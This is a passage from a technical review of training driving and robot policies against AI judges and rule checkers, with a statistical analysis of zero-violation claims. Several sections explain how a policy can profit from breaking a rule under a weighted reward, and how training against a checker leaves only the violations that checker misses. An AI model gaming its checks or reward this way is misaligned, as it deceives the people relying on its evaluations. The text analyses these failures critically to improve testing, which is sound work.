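*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how the team generated written constitutions for robots from pictures of everyday scenes. An image model edited harmless photographs to add a danger, such as a small child next to a recycling robot. A vision-language model then proposed good and bad instructions for the robot in each scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The team merged thousands of these rules into constitutions of different lengths.

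They also automated the search for exceptions. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, writes an amendment to cover it, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. Amending one constitution raised its score on the team's benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The amendments also tended to make the rules general and wordy, and so harder to turn into conditions that a program can check.

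With the best constitution, the model's verdicts on instructions matched human labels of undesirability in 84.3 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure how often a robot's actions were safe. The team did not use the constitution in training, but put it in the prompt when asking the model whether an instruction broke it. Sermanet and colleagues state that these constitutions are for research and not for uses that require safety guarantees.

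Waymo uses an AI judge on an industrial scale. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems, the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, which the company adapts from one underlying model. The Driver trains in simulation by reinforcement learning, with rewards and penalties for its actions. The Critic searches logs of real driving for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives and trains the Driver on them, and the Critic checks in simulation that the problem is gone.

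This second loop resembles Constitutional AI's critique and revision more closely than any of the academic driving methods do. But Waymo mentions no written principles and does not explain what counts as poor driving for the Critic. The Driver and the Critic also come from the same underlying model, so if that model misinterprets a scene, the Driver could make a mistake that the Critic fails to flag. Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. The company reports more than 100 million driverless miles and over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. The crash figure does not measure how often the cars break a particular rule.

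### Preference pairs from rule scores

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a program instead of an AI model to score each trajectory, and the training turns the scores into preferences. This is not strictly AI feedback, but it uses the same DPO formula as *VL-DPO* and shows what changes when a fixed set of rules replaces the AI model.

The team starts from two faults of imitation learning. First, a path that differs only slightly from the human driver's produces a tiny training error, even if it clips a parked car. Second, the error is symmetrical, so in an emergency stop, halting 2 metres later than the human did is penalised as much as halting 2 metres earlier, although only the later stop risks hitting the vehicle in front.

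Their policy chooses from a fixed set of typical human paths. For each path, the NAVSIM simulator calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for the time left before a possible collision, and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a path with a value of 0 on either scores 0, whatever its other values.

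In the first stage of training, each path gets a target probability that rises with both its score and its similarity to the human path. The team adds the logarithms of the two, which amounts to multiplying them, so in principle a path that scores 0 gets a target of 0, however similar it is to the human path. With a weighted sum, enough similarity could outweigh a score of 0 for a collision.

The second stage uses preference pairs. The policy proposes several paths, and the one with the best combined rating becomes the preferred path. Shang and colleagues reject an unsafe path that closely resembles the human driver's path or the preferred one, so the policy has to learn the small difference that makes the rejected path dangerous. Pairing the preferred path with the worst one would teach little, since a good policy already avoids obvious mistakes such as driving straight into a wall.

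The method scored 90.0 overall on NAVSIM, about 2 points more than the best earlier methods, while the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. Even with a multiplied score and well-chosen pairs, training moved the policy closer to the target but did not reach it. The method also used the same score for training and testing. More importantly for critical rules, that score has no term for red lights, crossings or right of way.

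### Three checks from the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) report zero violations of a critical rule using a design that divides the work between an AI model and a logic program. They took the policy that had never slowed for pedestrians after imitation alone and trained it further against three checks based on the UK Highway Code.

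The policy receives a front camera image, the car's speed and other readings, and a route command. It outputs a throttle value from 0 to 1, a steering value from −1 to 1, and a written explanation. The team first trained it on about 20,000 images to copy a rule-based program that drove in the CARLA simulator. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the training procedure samples four slightly different actions for each recorded image and scores them.

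Scoring an action involves several components. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, extracts facts from the image, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. PyReason, a logic engine, works out from these facts which rules apply and with what thresholds. A simple model of vehicle motion projects where the action would take the car a moment later. The program then applies the checks:

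- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** The car must not exceed the lowest of four limits, set by the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The gap must be at least the normal stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle.
- **Road-user priority (Rule H).** In certain situations, such as a pedestrian at a zebra crossing or waiting to cross a road into which the car is turning, the action must begin to slow the car.

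Unlike *VL-DPO*, this design lets an outsider read the rule and dispute it. The AI model supplies only the facts, but if it misses a pedestrian, the rule does not activate.

Each check gives +1 if the action passes, −1 if it fails and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. With n rules active, the reward is

R = (sum of the scores ÷ n) + 0.05 × (rules passed ÷ n) − D

D is the squared distance, calculated from throttle and steering, between the policy's action and the expert's action in the same recording. This last term keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. The reward has no term for reaching the destination.

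Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods, all of which score an action relative to the others sampled for the same image. GRPO takes the action's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. GDPO does this separately for the rule score and the distance from the expert, so that neither dominates just because its numbers vary more. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide by the spread. It also drops a term that the other two methods use to discourage the policy from drifting from its starting point.

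The test used about 3,600 images held back from training. The paper gives an average score per rule, from −1 to +1, for the images in which the rule was active. A score of s corresponds to a violation rate of (1 − s) ÷ 2, which gives these figures:

| | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed violations | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
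| Following-distance violations | 12.7% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Priority violations | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |

The three methods have similar overall pass rates, and the gaps are smaller than the reported variation between runs. The only clear difference is in the last row, where Dr. GRPO alone reached zero.

The pass rate for speed improved most on icy roads, rising from under half to 100 per cent. The recorded drives covered clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model may have mislabelled some roads as icy. Following distance hardly improved. Dagda and colleagues think this is because it depends on what other vehicles do over a longer period, while slowing for a pedestrian is a single decision.

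### What passing the priority check involves

The result improves on a policy that ignored pedestrians, but the priority check is much weaker than a rule to give way. As the paper describes it, an action fails only if the car does not begin to slow, so a car that slows from 50 to 48 km/h in front of an occupied zebra crossing passes, as does one that stops.

The test is also open-loop, with the policy predicting five actions ahead from each recorded image. It therefore doesn't show whether the car would have stopped before the crossing or kept slowing after the first moment. The team names closed-loop testing as future work.

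Slowing down helps with all three checks. It lowers the speed, tends to widen the gap to the vehicle ahead and satisfies the priority rule directly. As expected, the best variant, the Dr. GRPO policy, slows more than the other two. When driving straight ahead, it brakes in 38.7 per cent of cases, against about 30 per cent for the others, and accelerates in 4 per cent, against about 10. A policy that slowed in every image would have no priority violations. The study doesn't compare its policies with such a baseline, which would have been easy to add and would have shown how hard the check is to pass.

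The policy appears to have learned more than to stop. Its average throttle error, measured against the expert, fell from 47 per cent of the full range after imitation to 19 per cent. It also matched the expert better than the other variants did on both throttle and steering, which would be unlikely if it just closed the throttle everywhere. Still, a 19 per cent average error leaves room for a good deal of unnecessary slowing, and the improvement was from a weak starting point.

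### Checking the tables

Dagda and colleagues also retrained the Dr. GRPO policy three more times, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. These are the resulting violation rates:

| Rules in the reward | Priority | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

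The team concludes that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. This holds for following distance but not for priority. Leaving out the speed rule raises priority violations to 5.4 per cent, nearly as much as leaving out the priority rule does.

The second row is more surprising. After imitation alone, the policy failed the priority check every time. After further training that never rewarded slowing for pedestrians, it failed only 6.1 per cent of the time, if the two figures count the same images. Most of the improvement would then have come from something other than the priority rule. The speed and distance rules may have taught the policy to slow in general, or the distance term, which kept pulling the policy towards the expert's actions, may have corrected a poorly trained starting point. A run with the distance term and no rules would help to separate these explanations,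 but the study did not include one.

Of the six versions the team trained on rules, only one reached zero. The other five ended between 4.4 and 6.1 per cent. The abstract does not make clear that the zero depends on one particular training method and on including all three rules in the reward.

The table of retrained versions gives the full version's priority violations as 0.00 ± 0.10 per cent, where the second number is the standard deviation over three runs. These two numbers are hard to reconcile. Violation rates can't be negative, so an average of exactly zero would mean that all three runs had zero violations, and the standard deviation would then be zero too. Rounding is one possible explanation. If one run had a rate of about 0.14 per cent and the other two had none, the average would be slightly above zero but round to 0.0, and the standard deviation would round to 0.1.

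The following-distance rates also differ for what should be the same version, at 10.1 per cent based on the per-rule scores and 5.9 per cent in the retraining table. The per-rule scores count only images in which the rule was active, so the retraining table may divide by a larger number. The two tables also give different steering errors for this version, 5.36 and 6.50 per cent, which suggests they come from different runs.

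The most important missing figure is the number of images in which the priority rule was active, because nobody can calculate an upper confidence bound for the zero without it. That number is the exposure, not the total of 3,600 images, just as the 400 approaches were not the exposure in the earlier crossing example. For following distance, the scores fit 20, 17 and 16 failures in 158 images, or the same proportions of some multiple of 158, so that rule may have been active in few images. The imitation policy failed every active priority check, and its overall violation rate was 7.07 per cent. If that rate counts images, the priority rule can have been active in at most about 250 of them. Many of those could be successive frames of a single approach, so there may be even fewer independent occasions.

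### Why a reward is only a pressure

Under this study's reward, a policy can gain by breaking a rule. Suppose all three rules are active. Before the distance term, an action that passes every check earns 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and an action that breaks one rule earns (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 + 0.05 × 2 ÷ 3 = 0.367, a difference of 0.683. If the lawful action's squared distance from the expert's action exceeds the unlawful action's by more than 0.683, the unlawful action gets the higher reward, and training makes it more likely.

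Suppose the expert in a recording drove past a waiting pedestrian with the throttle at 0.9. An action that copies the expert breaks the priority rule but has a distance of 0, so its reward is 0.367. Closing the throttle completely, with the same steering, obeys the rule but has a squared distance of 0.81, so its reward is 1.05 − 0.81 = 0.24, which is lower than the reward for copying the expert. If the expert's throttle had been 0.5, the lawful action would have earned 1.05 − 0.25 = 0.80, well above the reward for copying.

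The trade-off therefore goes wrong only where the demonstration strongly contradicts the rule, and the result of zero suggests that this was rare or absent in the test images. Such a contradiction is plausible, however. The paper says the expert program reacts to red lights and to obstacles ahead but does not mention pedestrians, and the policy that copied it never slowed for pedestrians.

Adding rules makes the problem worse because it weakens each rule, including the critical ones. The reward averages over the active rules, so breaking one of n active rules lowers it by 2.05 ÷ n. That is 2.05 with one active rule, 0.683 with three and 0.205 with ten. With ten, a throttle difference of 0.46 is enough to make breaking a rule more rewarding than following it. The formula also gives every rule equal weight, so following a little too closely lowers the reward exactly as much as failing to slow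 for a child. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues would instead give priority to slowing for the child.

A developer could prevent this trade by giving the rules more weight. Throttle has a range of 1 and steering has a range of 2, so the squared distance can never exceed 1² + 2² = 5. Multiplying the rule terms by 8 would raise the penalty for one violation among three active rules to about 5.5, which is more than any similarity to the expert could offset.

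Another remedy is to stop adding the scores together. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained chat models with a separate preference model for each principle and compared several ways of combining their scores. One method used only the lowest score, so that a high score for detail could not offset a low one for toxicity. The choice of method did not measurably change how often judges preferred the resulting model. But the judges compared answers overall, so the test might not reveal whether a method prevented a rare, serious violation.

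Even a reward that always ranks the lawful action first can influence training only through the actions that are sampled. Dagda and colleagues' methods compare four actions for each image. If all four break the priority rule and do equally well on the other rules, their rule scores are identical and cancel out when the methods subtract the average. Only the distance from the expert then affects the update. Since the policy broke the priority rule almost every time at the start, it could learn to slow only from images where random variation produced an action that slowed the car. In an unusual scene where none of the four actions slows the car, the rule has no effect on the update.

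The policy can also lose what it has learned. During training with GRPO and GDPO, priority violations fell over the first three epochs (passes through the training data), then fluctuated between 10 and 35 per cent with frequent spikes, even though the reward had not changed. In the earlier *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models* (2024), a highway-driving agent earned part of its reward for following a language model's instructions. The share of its actions that matched those instructions rose during training, then settled at about 50 per cent.

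The reward is used only during training. On the road, the car runs only the network, which computes an action for every new scene, even one unlike anything in training. Constrained reinforcement learning treats a rule as a limit during training rather than as one of the terms summed into the reward, and a shield blocks any unsafe action the network proposes. A policy trained on rewards alone has neither safeguard, so evidence that it follows a rule has to come from testing.

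## Who decides that a rule was broken

A test's violation count depends on a checker's judgment of each event, so it reflects the checker's errors as well as the car's. A checker can miss real violations (its sensitivity is the share it catches) or flag lawful driving. Misses matter more for a claim of zero violations, because a false alarm contradicts the claim and gets investigated, while a missed violation looks the same as lawful driving in the results.

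### Three ways to miss a violation

Take the earlier example of a car that made 400 approaches to a crossing, with a recorded result of 0 violations in 25. Suppose pedestrians were really on the crossing in 28 approaches, and the car failed to yield in 3 of them. Any of these errors would hide the failures:

- The checker overlooks the pedestrian in those 3 approaches, perhaps because a parked van blocks the camera's view. The rule never activates, and the record shows 0 violations in 25.
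- The checker detects the pedestrian but misjudges the car, putting its speed at 1.8 metres per second when it was 2.5. The record shows 0 in 28.
- The checker measures everything correctly but applies a wrong formula, such as one that counts any slowing as yielding. The record again shows 0 in 28.

Missing a pedestrian is the checker's hardest error to notice, because the car's approach to that pedestrian is then left out of both the exposure and the count of violations. The missing approaches are also unlikely to be a random sample. A pedestrian who is hard for the checker to detect is probably hard for the car to detect too, so the missing approaches may be the ones where the car does worst.

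A checker can make several errors even when the rule is simple. *Generalist Meets Specialists* (Kang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the question of whether a vehicle ran a red light into four steps: identifying the vehicle and the signal, locating the stop line, tracking the vehicle, and establishing that it crossed while the light was red. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 81 per cent of the time.

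Rule-based programs make errors even when they have exact positions. *DriveCritic* reports trained human drivers' scores on EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's score. A car breaks the EPDMS lane-keeping rule by staying more than half a metre from the lane centre for over 2 seconds. The humans averaged 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1 on this rule, often because they had moved over for a good reason, such as passing a stopped vehicle. They averaged 0.97 to 0.98 on traffic lights. It seems more likely that the program misread some scenes than that trained drivers ran a red light in 2 or 3 per cent of them.

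### How well vision-language models read road scenes

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, measured the sensitivity of a vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, in the CARLA simulator. They staged three hazards: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction zone and a stopped school bus. Each hazard had two versions with different layouts and appearances, with 100 ten-second clips per version. The model judged every frame as safe or unsafe. The team reports accuracy and sensitivity, and the false-alarm rates below are calculated from those figures and the share of safe frames.

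| Hazard | Version | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | First | 84.1% | 1.7% |
| Emergency vehicle | Second | 98.5% | 9.2% |
| Construction zone | First | 90.4% | 0.3% |
| Construction zone | Second | 74.4% | 13.6% |
| School bus | First | 96.7% | 1.7% |
| School bus | Second | 96.2% | 28.1% |

The model caught about 96 per cent of the unsafe school-bus frames in both versions, but in the second version it also flagged more than a quarter of the safe ones. In the second construction zone, it missed a quarter of the unsafe frames. A single overall figure would hide these differences, so a developer needs the model's sensitivity for the specific rule and operating conditions in its claim.

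These figures mostly concern the first kind of error in the list above. The team marks the school-bus hazard as starting when the bus activates its stop sign, regardless of what the car does next. The test therefore measures whether the model detects that a rule applies more than whether it can evaluate the car's response.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues included a dummy checker that labels every frame safe. It caught no violations, yet its accuracy reached 66.6 per cent in one version. If fewer than 1 in 100 frames from ordinary roads contained a violation, the same checker would be more than 99 per cent accurate there.

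Sensitivity also looks higher when it is measured per event instead of per frame. If one flagged frame is enough to catch an event, GPT-5-mini caught 97 per cent of the emergency-vehicle events and all of the others. Events are a sensible unit because a violation usually lasts for many frames, but requiring only one flagged frame is lenient. At 10 frames a second, a checker that flagged 8 per cent of frames at random would catch more than 98 per cent of events lasting 5 seconds. A small classifier that the team trained on the model's labels flagged 8.3 per cent of frames during half an hour of hazard-free driving, until smoothing over time cut this to 1 per cent.

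Slow queries cause further misses. GPT-5-mini took about 3 seconds per query, so the team labelled only one frame in ten when using a vision-language model to label training data, and assumed that the next nine had the same label. A violation that begins and ends within a second could fall between two labelled frames.

Footage from real roads seems to be harder. Kang and colleagues tested their system, a small vision-language model that calls specialist detection tools, on 1,999 yes-or-no questions from a traffic-police deployment, covering six kinds of violation. It answered 75.9 per cent correctly, compared with about 65.6 per cent for the best vision-language model without those tools. Random guessing would get about half right.

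### Judging how the car drove

Once a checker establishes that a rule applies, it has to judge the driving. *DriveCritic* compared several judges with human preferences on 1,166 pairs of paths. EPDMS matched the human choice in 41.4 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in 55.2 per cent, and a smaller model trained for the task in 76.0 per cent.

EPDMS did worse than a coin toss because the team looked for scenes in which a human driver loses points under EPDMS, then paired the human's driving with an alternative that often scored better. The 41.4 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how often EPDMS agrees with people on ordinary driving, but it confirms that fixed thresholds and human judgement differ in some recognisable situations, such as edging around a stopped vehicle.

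The trained judge's result is also less impressive than it looks. One path in every pair came from the human driver, and the annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. Always choosing the human driver's path would have given 78.2 per cent agreement, slightly more than the judge achieved, though the judge's input did not identify which path that was. A single author labelled the whole test set, so the "human preference" labels reflect one expert's judgement. Swapping the order of the two paths changed the judge's verdict in 18.2 per cent of pairs.

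*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators whether short stretches of human driving were reasonable. It also concentrated on scenes in which the driver scored badly on fixed rules. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 reached 48.6 per cent, Gemini 3.1 reached 56.6 and EPDMS 57.7. At one threshold GPT-5.4 classified 76.7 per cent of the drives correctly, but approving every drive would have been equally accurate, because 76.7 per cent of them were reasonable. Newer models may do better, but a developer can find out only by testing the model it uses.

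Sun and colleagues' system reached 78.9 per cent. A vision-language model selects which of seven rules are relevant to the scene, and ordinary programs then calculate how well the car met them. Leaving the calculation to programs makes sense because vision-language models are poor at judging distances.

However, it also lets violations disappear. When annotators had called a drive reasonable but it scored low on a rule, the team trained the model to treat that rule as irrelevant to the scene. A car that crosses into the opposite lane to get around roadworks can then score a perfect 1.00. This is sensible for measuring driving quality, but when counting violations it would treat the rule as never having applied, which would remove a justified violation from both the count and the exposure.

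### One checker for training and testing

A policy trained on a checker's verdicts learns whatever satisfies that checker, including rule violations the checker misses, and testing the policy with the same checker can't reveal those violations.

Suppose a policy meets 100 occupied crossings and fails to yield at 30 of them. At 10 of the 100, the pedestrian is beside a parked van, where the checker never detects anyone. The policy fails at 3 of those 10 and at 27 of the other 90. The checker flags 27 of the 30 failures, so its sensitivity is 90 per cent.

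Training then penalises only the failures that the checker flags, so the policy learns to yield at the 90 crossings without a van but receives no penalty for failing to yield at the other 10. Afterwards the same checker reports 0 violations in 90. If the car still fails at 3 of the crossings with vans, the checker misses all 3, and its sensitivity to the remaining violations is zero. If slowing down reduces the policy's reward, training might even teach it to drive through whenever there is a van. Failures would then rise from 3 to 10 while the reported figure stayed at zero.

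The 90 per cent figure was correct for the checker before training, but it doesn't apply afterwards, because training removes the violations the checker can detect and leaves the others. Safe behaviour learned at the 90 crossings might carry over to the other 10, but a test with the same checker can't show whether it did.

Such a test still has some value. Dagda and colleagues, for example, scored new images with the same checks that had supplied the reward. The results show that the policy learned more than the right answers for its training images, but they are weak evidence that it follows the rule itself, because nothing in the test is independent of the checks.

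In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) show how far a measure used in training can differ from what a car does. They studied whether a driving model carries out its stated decisions, such as "slow down". They used a fixed rule to infer the decision from the planned path. For example, a path ending below 0.5 metres per second counts as a stop. After training against this rule, the model's plans contradicted its stated decisions on 1.8 per cent of frames, compared with 83.5 per cent for MindDrive, the earlier model it builds on.

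When the team applied the rule to the car's actual motion, the motion contradicted the trained model's decisions on 52.4 per cent of frames and MindDrive's on 69.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining contradictions to replanning, since a new plan replaces each one before the car has finished it. For a third model, SimLingo, the plans contradicted the decisions on 49.3 per cent of frames, but the motion did so on only 21.0 per cent. The new model therefore ranks far ahead of SimLingo when judged by plans, the measure used in training, but behind it when judged by motion.

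### Zeros that hold by construction

In some systems the planner directly enforces the condition that the evaluation later checks. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, report violations of a "soft constraint" at a rate of 0.0 per cent. The constraint is a function φ that they fitted to recorded human driving, using the model

p(next state | current state) ∝ exp(−φ)

so φ is close to zero for movements that human drivers often make and larger for unusual ones. Their planner has to keep φ at or below 0.05. The evaluation counts a violation at every time step where φ is above 0.05. A zero therefore means that the planner met its own constraint.

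Other results in the paper show that this zero does little to distinguish good driving from bad. On one set of recordings, all four planning methods scored 0.00 per cent. On another, a simple method called beam search scored 0.00 per cent on the soft constraint but broke the limit on speed and dynamics 32.2 per cent of the time. The other three methods broke that limit far less often but had soft-constraint violation rates of 0.06 to 0.08 per cent.

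Geng and colleagues also tested their planner on roundabouts and motorways without retraining it. The soft-constraint rate was again 0.00 per cent. The planner broke the speed limit 3.3 to 3.6 per cent of the time. It broke the collision constraint, which requires a 10-metre gap to the vehicle ahead, 4.6 to 4.7 per cent of the time.

The result of zero violations shows that the planner can find paths within the learned limit on more than 1,000 unfamiliar trajectories, so the limit is loose enough to be usable. It doesn't show that φ captures how people drive. A fairer test would be to fit a second function to different recordings, keep it out of the planner, and count how often the planned paths violate it.

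Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) report a similar result in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*. Their monitor predicts whether a car is about to break Chinese motorway rules on speed, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. If so, the system replaces the car's plan with a lawful one. The same monitor also counts the violations. On recorded motorway traffic, the system raised the compliance rate from 13.85 to 84.46 per cent and reduced "active violations" to 0 per cent.

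The remaining 15.54 per cent did not comply. The paper attributes these violations to cars that were already breaking a rule when they entered the recording, and to passive violations, which are caused by the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. Both categories are reasonable, but the 0 per cent figure depends on how the team divides the violations. A driver who makes no effort to restore the gap after a cut-in eventually shares the blame, so an independent count would need a time limit for restoring it, such as the 3 seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues allow.

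The monitor also determines when some of the rules apply. The recordings don't include drivers' intentions, so the team inferred an intended lane change from a sideways speed above 0.25 metres per second. A car that took more than 14 seconds to drift steadily across a 3.5-metre lane would never trigger the lane-change check. The recordings also came from congested roads, and the team doubled all speeds and distances to make the data more useful. The starting figure of 13.85 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how lawfully people drive.

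Ma and colleagues show that once a monitor has detected a violation, a controller can usually bring the car back into compliance quickly. But we can't tell from their count whether the monitor detects every violation.

### How to measure a checker

The most direct way to measure a checker's sensitivity is to plant violations. A tester stages drives known to break the rule, runs the checker on them and counts how many it flags. If it flags 97 out of 100, its sensitivity on drives like these is probably about 97 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence it is at least 92 per cent. A checker that catches only half of all violations roughly doubles the upper confidence bound on the policy's violation rate.

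Planted violations are often too obvious. A car that speeds past a school bus in daylight is easy to flag, but a policy trained against the checker is more likely to commit violations that are hard for the checker to detect. The set should therefore include partly hidden pedestrians, speeds just over the threshold, and any violations found in the trained policy by other means. To measure false alarms, it should also include lawful drives that look similar, such as passing a parked school bus with its stop arm folded in.

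People should also review a random sample of the events that the checker passed. When a checker reports zero violations, there are no flagged events to review, so any error must be among the events it passed. The sample must include events that the checker classified as outside the rule. In the crossing example, these are the 375 approaches in which it detected nobody on the crossing.

Suppose reviewers watch 200 of the 375, chosen at random, and find no pedestrian on the crossing. If 4 of the 375 approaches had an overlooked pedestrian, a random sample of 200 would miss all 4 less than 5 per cent of the time, so the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that there are at most 3. But even 3 would matter compared with a recorded exposure of 25, so in a test this small the reviewers should watch all 375.

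Zhang and colleagues reviewed their training data in a similar way. A vision-language model checked it blind for decisions that contradicted the scene and for descriptions that included nonexistent objects or left out real ones. When an error came from a rule or template, the team fixed that rule or template, regenerated the records and reviewed them again. Human experts then checked a random sample. A developer could improve a checker in the same way, but would then need to rerun the whole test with the corrected version.

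A second checker can reveal violations the first one misses. Suppose checker A flags 18 violations and checker B flags 20, all of them real, with 15 in common. A caught 15 of B's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 75 per cent, and B caught 15 of A's 18, or 83 per cent. If their misses are independent, the estimated total is 18 × 20 ÷ 15 = 24. Together they found 23, which leaves about one that neither found.

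The estimate is too low if both checkers tend to miss the same events, which is likely when they use the same cameras or the same underlying model. It is better to pair a camera-based checker with one that uses laser measurements, and to have different people write the two formulas. The calculation also requires some violations, so a developer would have to run it on an earlier version of the policy or on human driving. In the final test, one confirmed violation from the second checker is enough to disprove a count of zero.

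In simulation, the tester can also compare the checker with the simulator's records, which include the exact position of every pedestrian and the state of every stop arm. Applying the same formula to those records reveals any errors the checker makes in reading the images. It doesn't reveal a wrong formula, because both results would contain the same mistake. Someone who knows the law has to review the drives to catch that. The checker may also read real images less accurately than simulated ones.

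Several of these methods rely on human reviewers, who also make mistakes. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) found that the best model correctly answered 57 per cent of questions about road scenes, compared with a human baseline of 62.5 per cent. The best human score was 65 per cent when people saw the images as an animation and 56 per cent when they saw a collage. Mistakes also happen in live operation. For example, a remote assistant gave a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus.

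Human review is still useful because reviewers are likely to make different mistakes from the checker. The policy has not trained on their verdicts, so there is no reason to expect its remaining violations to be ones that people overlook. This no longer holds if the checker learned from the same reviewers' choices. A developer can also measure how often reviewers miss violations by planting some in the drives they watch. If reviewers find 18 out of 20, they probably miss about a tenth of all violations, and the analysis can allow for that.

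Having two people review each drive separately reduces the misses further. If each independently missed a tenth of the violations, only 1 in 100 would be missed by both. In practice, some violations are hard for anyone to see, such as a failure to yield to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so the reviewers also need footage from another angle.

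## How much testing a zero needs

Even if the checker never errs, a test with no violations only puts an upper confidence bound on the true violation rate, and that bound falls as exposure increases.

### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the chance that the policy breaks the rule on one occasion when it applies. The chance that it complies is 1 − p, and the chance that it complies on all n independent occasions is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95 per cent is the value of p at which only 5 per cent of such tests would come out clean:

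(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial has found no cases of a side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975.

The last column below shows what each bound would allow in a fleet that meets 100,000 occupied crossings a day.

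| Trials, all clean | Exact bound | 3/n | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 13,900 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| 3,600 | 0.083% | 0.083% | 83 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 every ten days |

A target of one violation in a million occasions therefore takes about 3 million clean trials.

The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 tests of this size would have no violations. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. The bound is about 4.6/n at 99 per cent confidence and 0.7/n at 50 per cent. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for vehicle components. At that level, 20 trials without a violation give a bound of 3.4 per cent instead of 13.9.

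To pass such a test reliably, a policy has to be much better than the target. Showing that the violation rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a violation. A policy with a true rate of 0.5 per cent meets the target but would pass only 22 per cent of the time. A policy with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass 74 per cent of the time. A single violation in the 299 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 per cent, and the developer would need about 470 trials in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

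Road tests of research vehicles tend to be small. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested two policies in a full-size electric van in Madison, Wisconsin, with 20 trials of each policy in each of three scenarios. Both policies had trained only in the CARLA simulator, partly on AI feedback. In the hardest scenario, the van had to stop at a stop sign, with a pedestrian near the crossing in some trials. The safety driver intervened in 4 of 20 trials with one policy and 16 of 20 with the other.

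With 4 interventions in 20 trials, the upper bound on the intervention rate is about 40 per cent. With none, it would still have been 13.9 per cent. Twenty trials were far too few to show that either policy was safe, though they did show that one was better than the other, because the 95 per cent intervals (roughly 6 to 44 per cent and 56 to 94 per cent) do not overlap. The team presents the test as a proof of concept.

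The operating conditions were narrow too. The van drove at one site for each scenario, on a single day, at no more than 15 km/h. In simulation, the better policy completed 57 per cent of new routes in the town where it had trained, but between 0 and 10 per cent of routes in four other towns. More trials in the first town would have made the estimate for that town more precise, but would not have revealed the low completion rates in the others.

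### Why frames are not trials

Dagda and colleagues tested on about 3,600 images, and their best policy had no violations of the priority check. They chose the scenes so that each rule would be active in enough frames for meaningful statistics. But frames a fraction of a second apart show the same pedestrian and crossing, with the car moving at almost the same speed. A policy that responds correctly to one frame will probably respond correctly to the next, so the next frame adds little evidence. The team filtered out repeated frames recorded while the car stood still, but not successive frames recorded while it was moving.

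The paper doesn't give the number of separate encounters. Suppose there were 60, with 60 frames each. If the policy either handles an encounter correctly throughout or fails throughout, the test contains 60 trials, and the bound is 4.9 per cent instead of 0.083 per cent.

Even that bound is too low, because the priority rule was probably active in at most about 250 of the images. If those images came from 10 approaches, the bound would be 26 per cent.

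The truth usually lies between complete independence and complete dependence. Statisticians describe it with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when frames from the same encounter are no more alike than frames from different ones, and 1 when they always give the same result. With N frames in groups of m,

effective number of trials = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 3,600 frames in 60 encounters, this gives:

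| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 0.083% |
| 0.1 | 522 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 118 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

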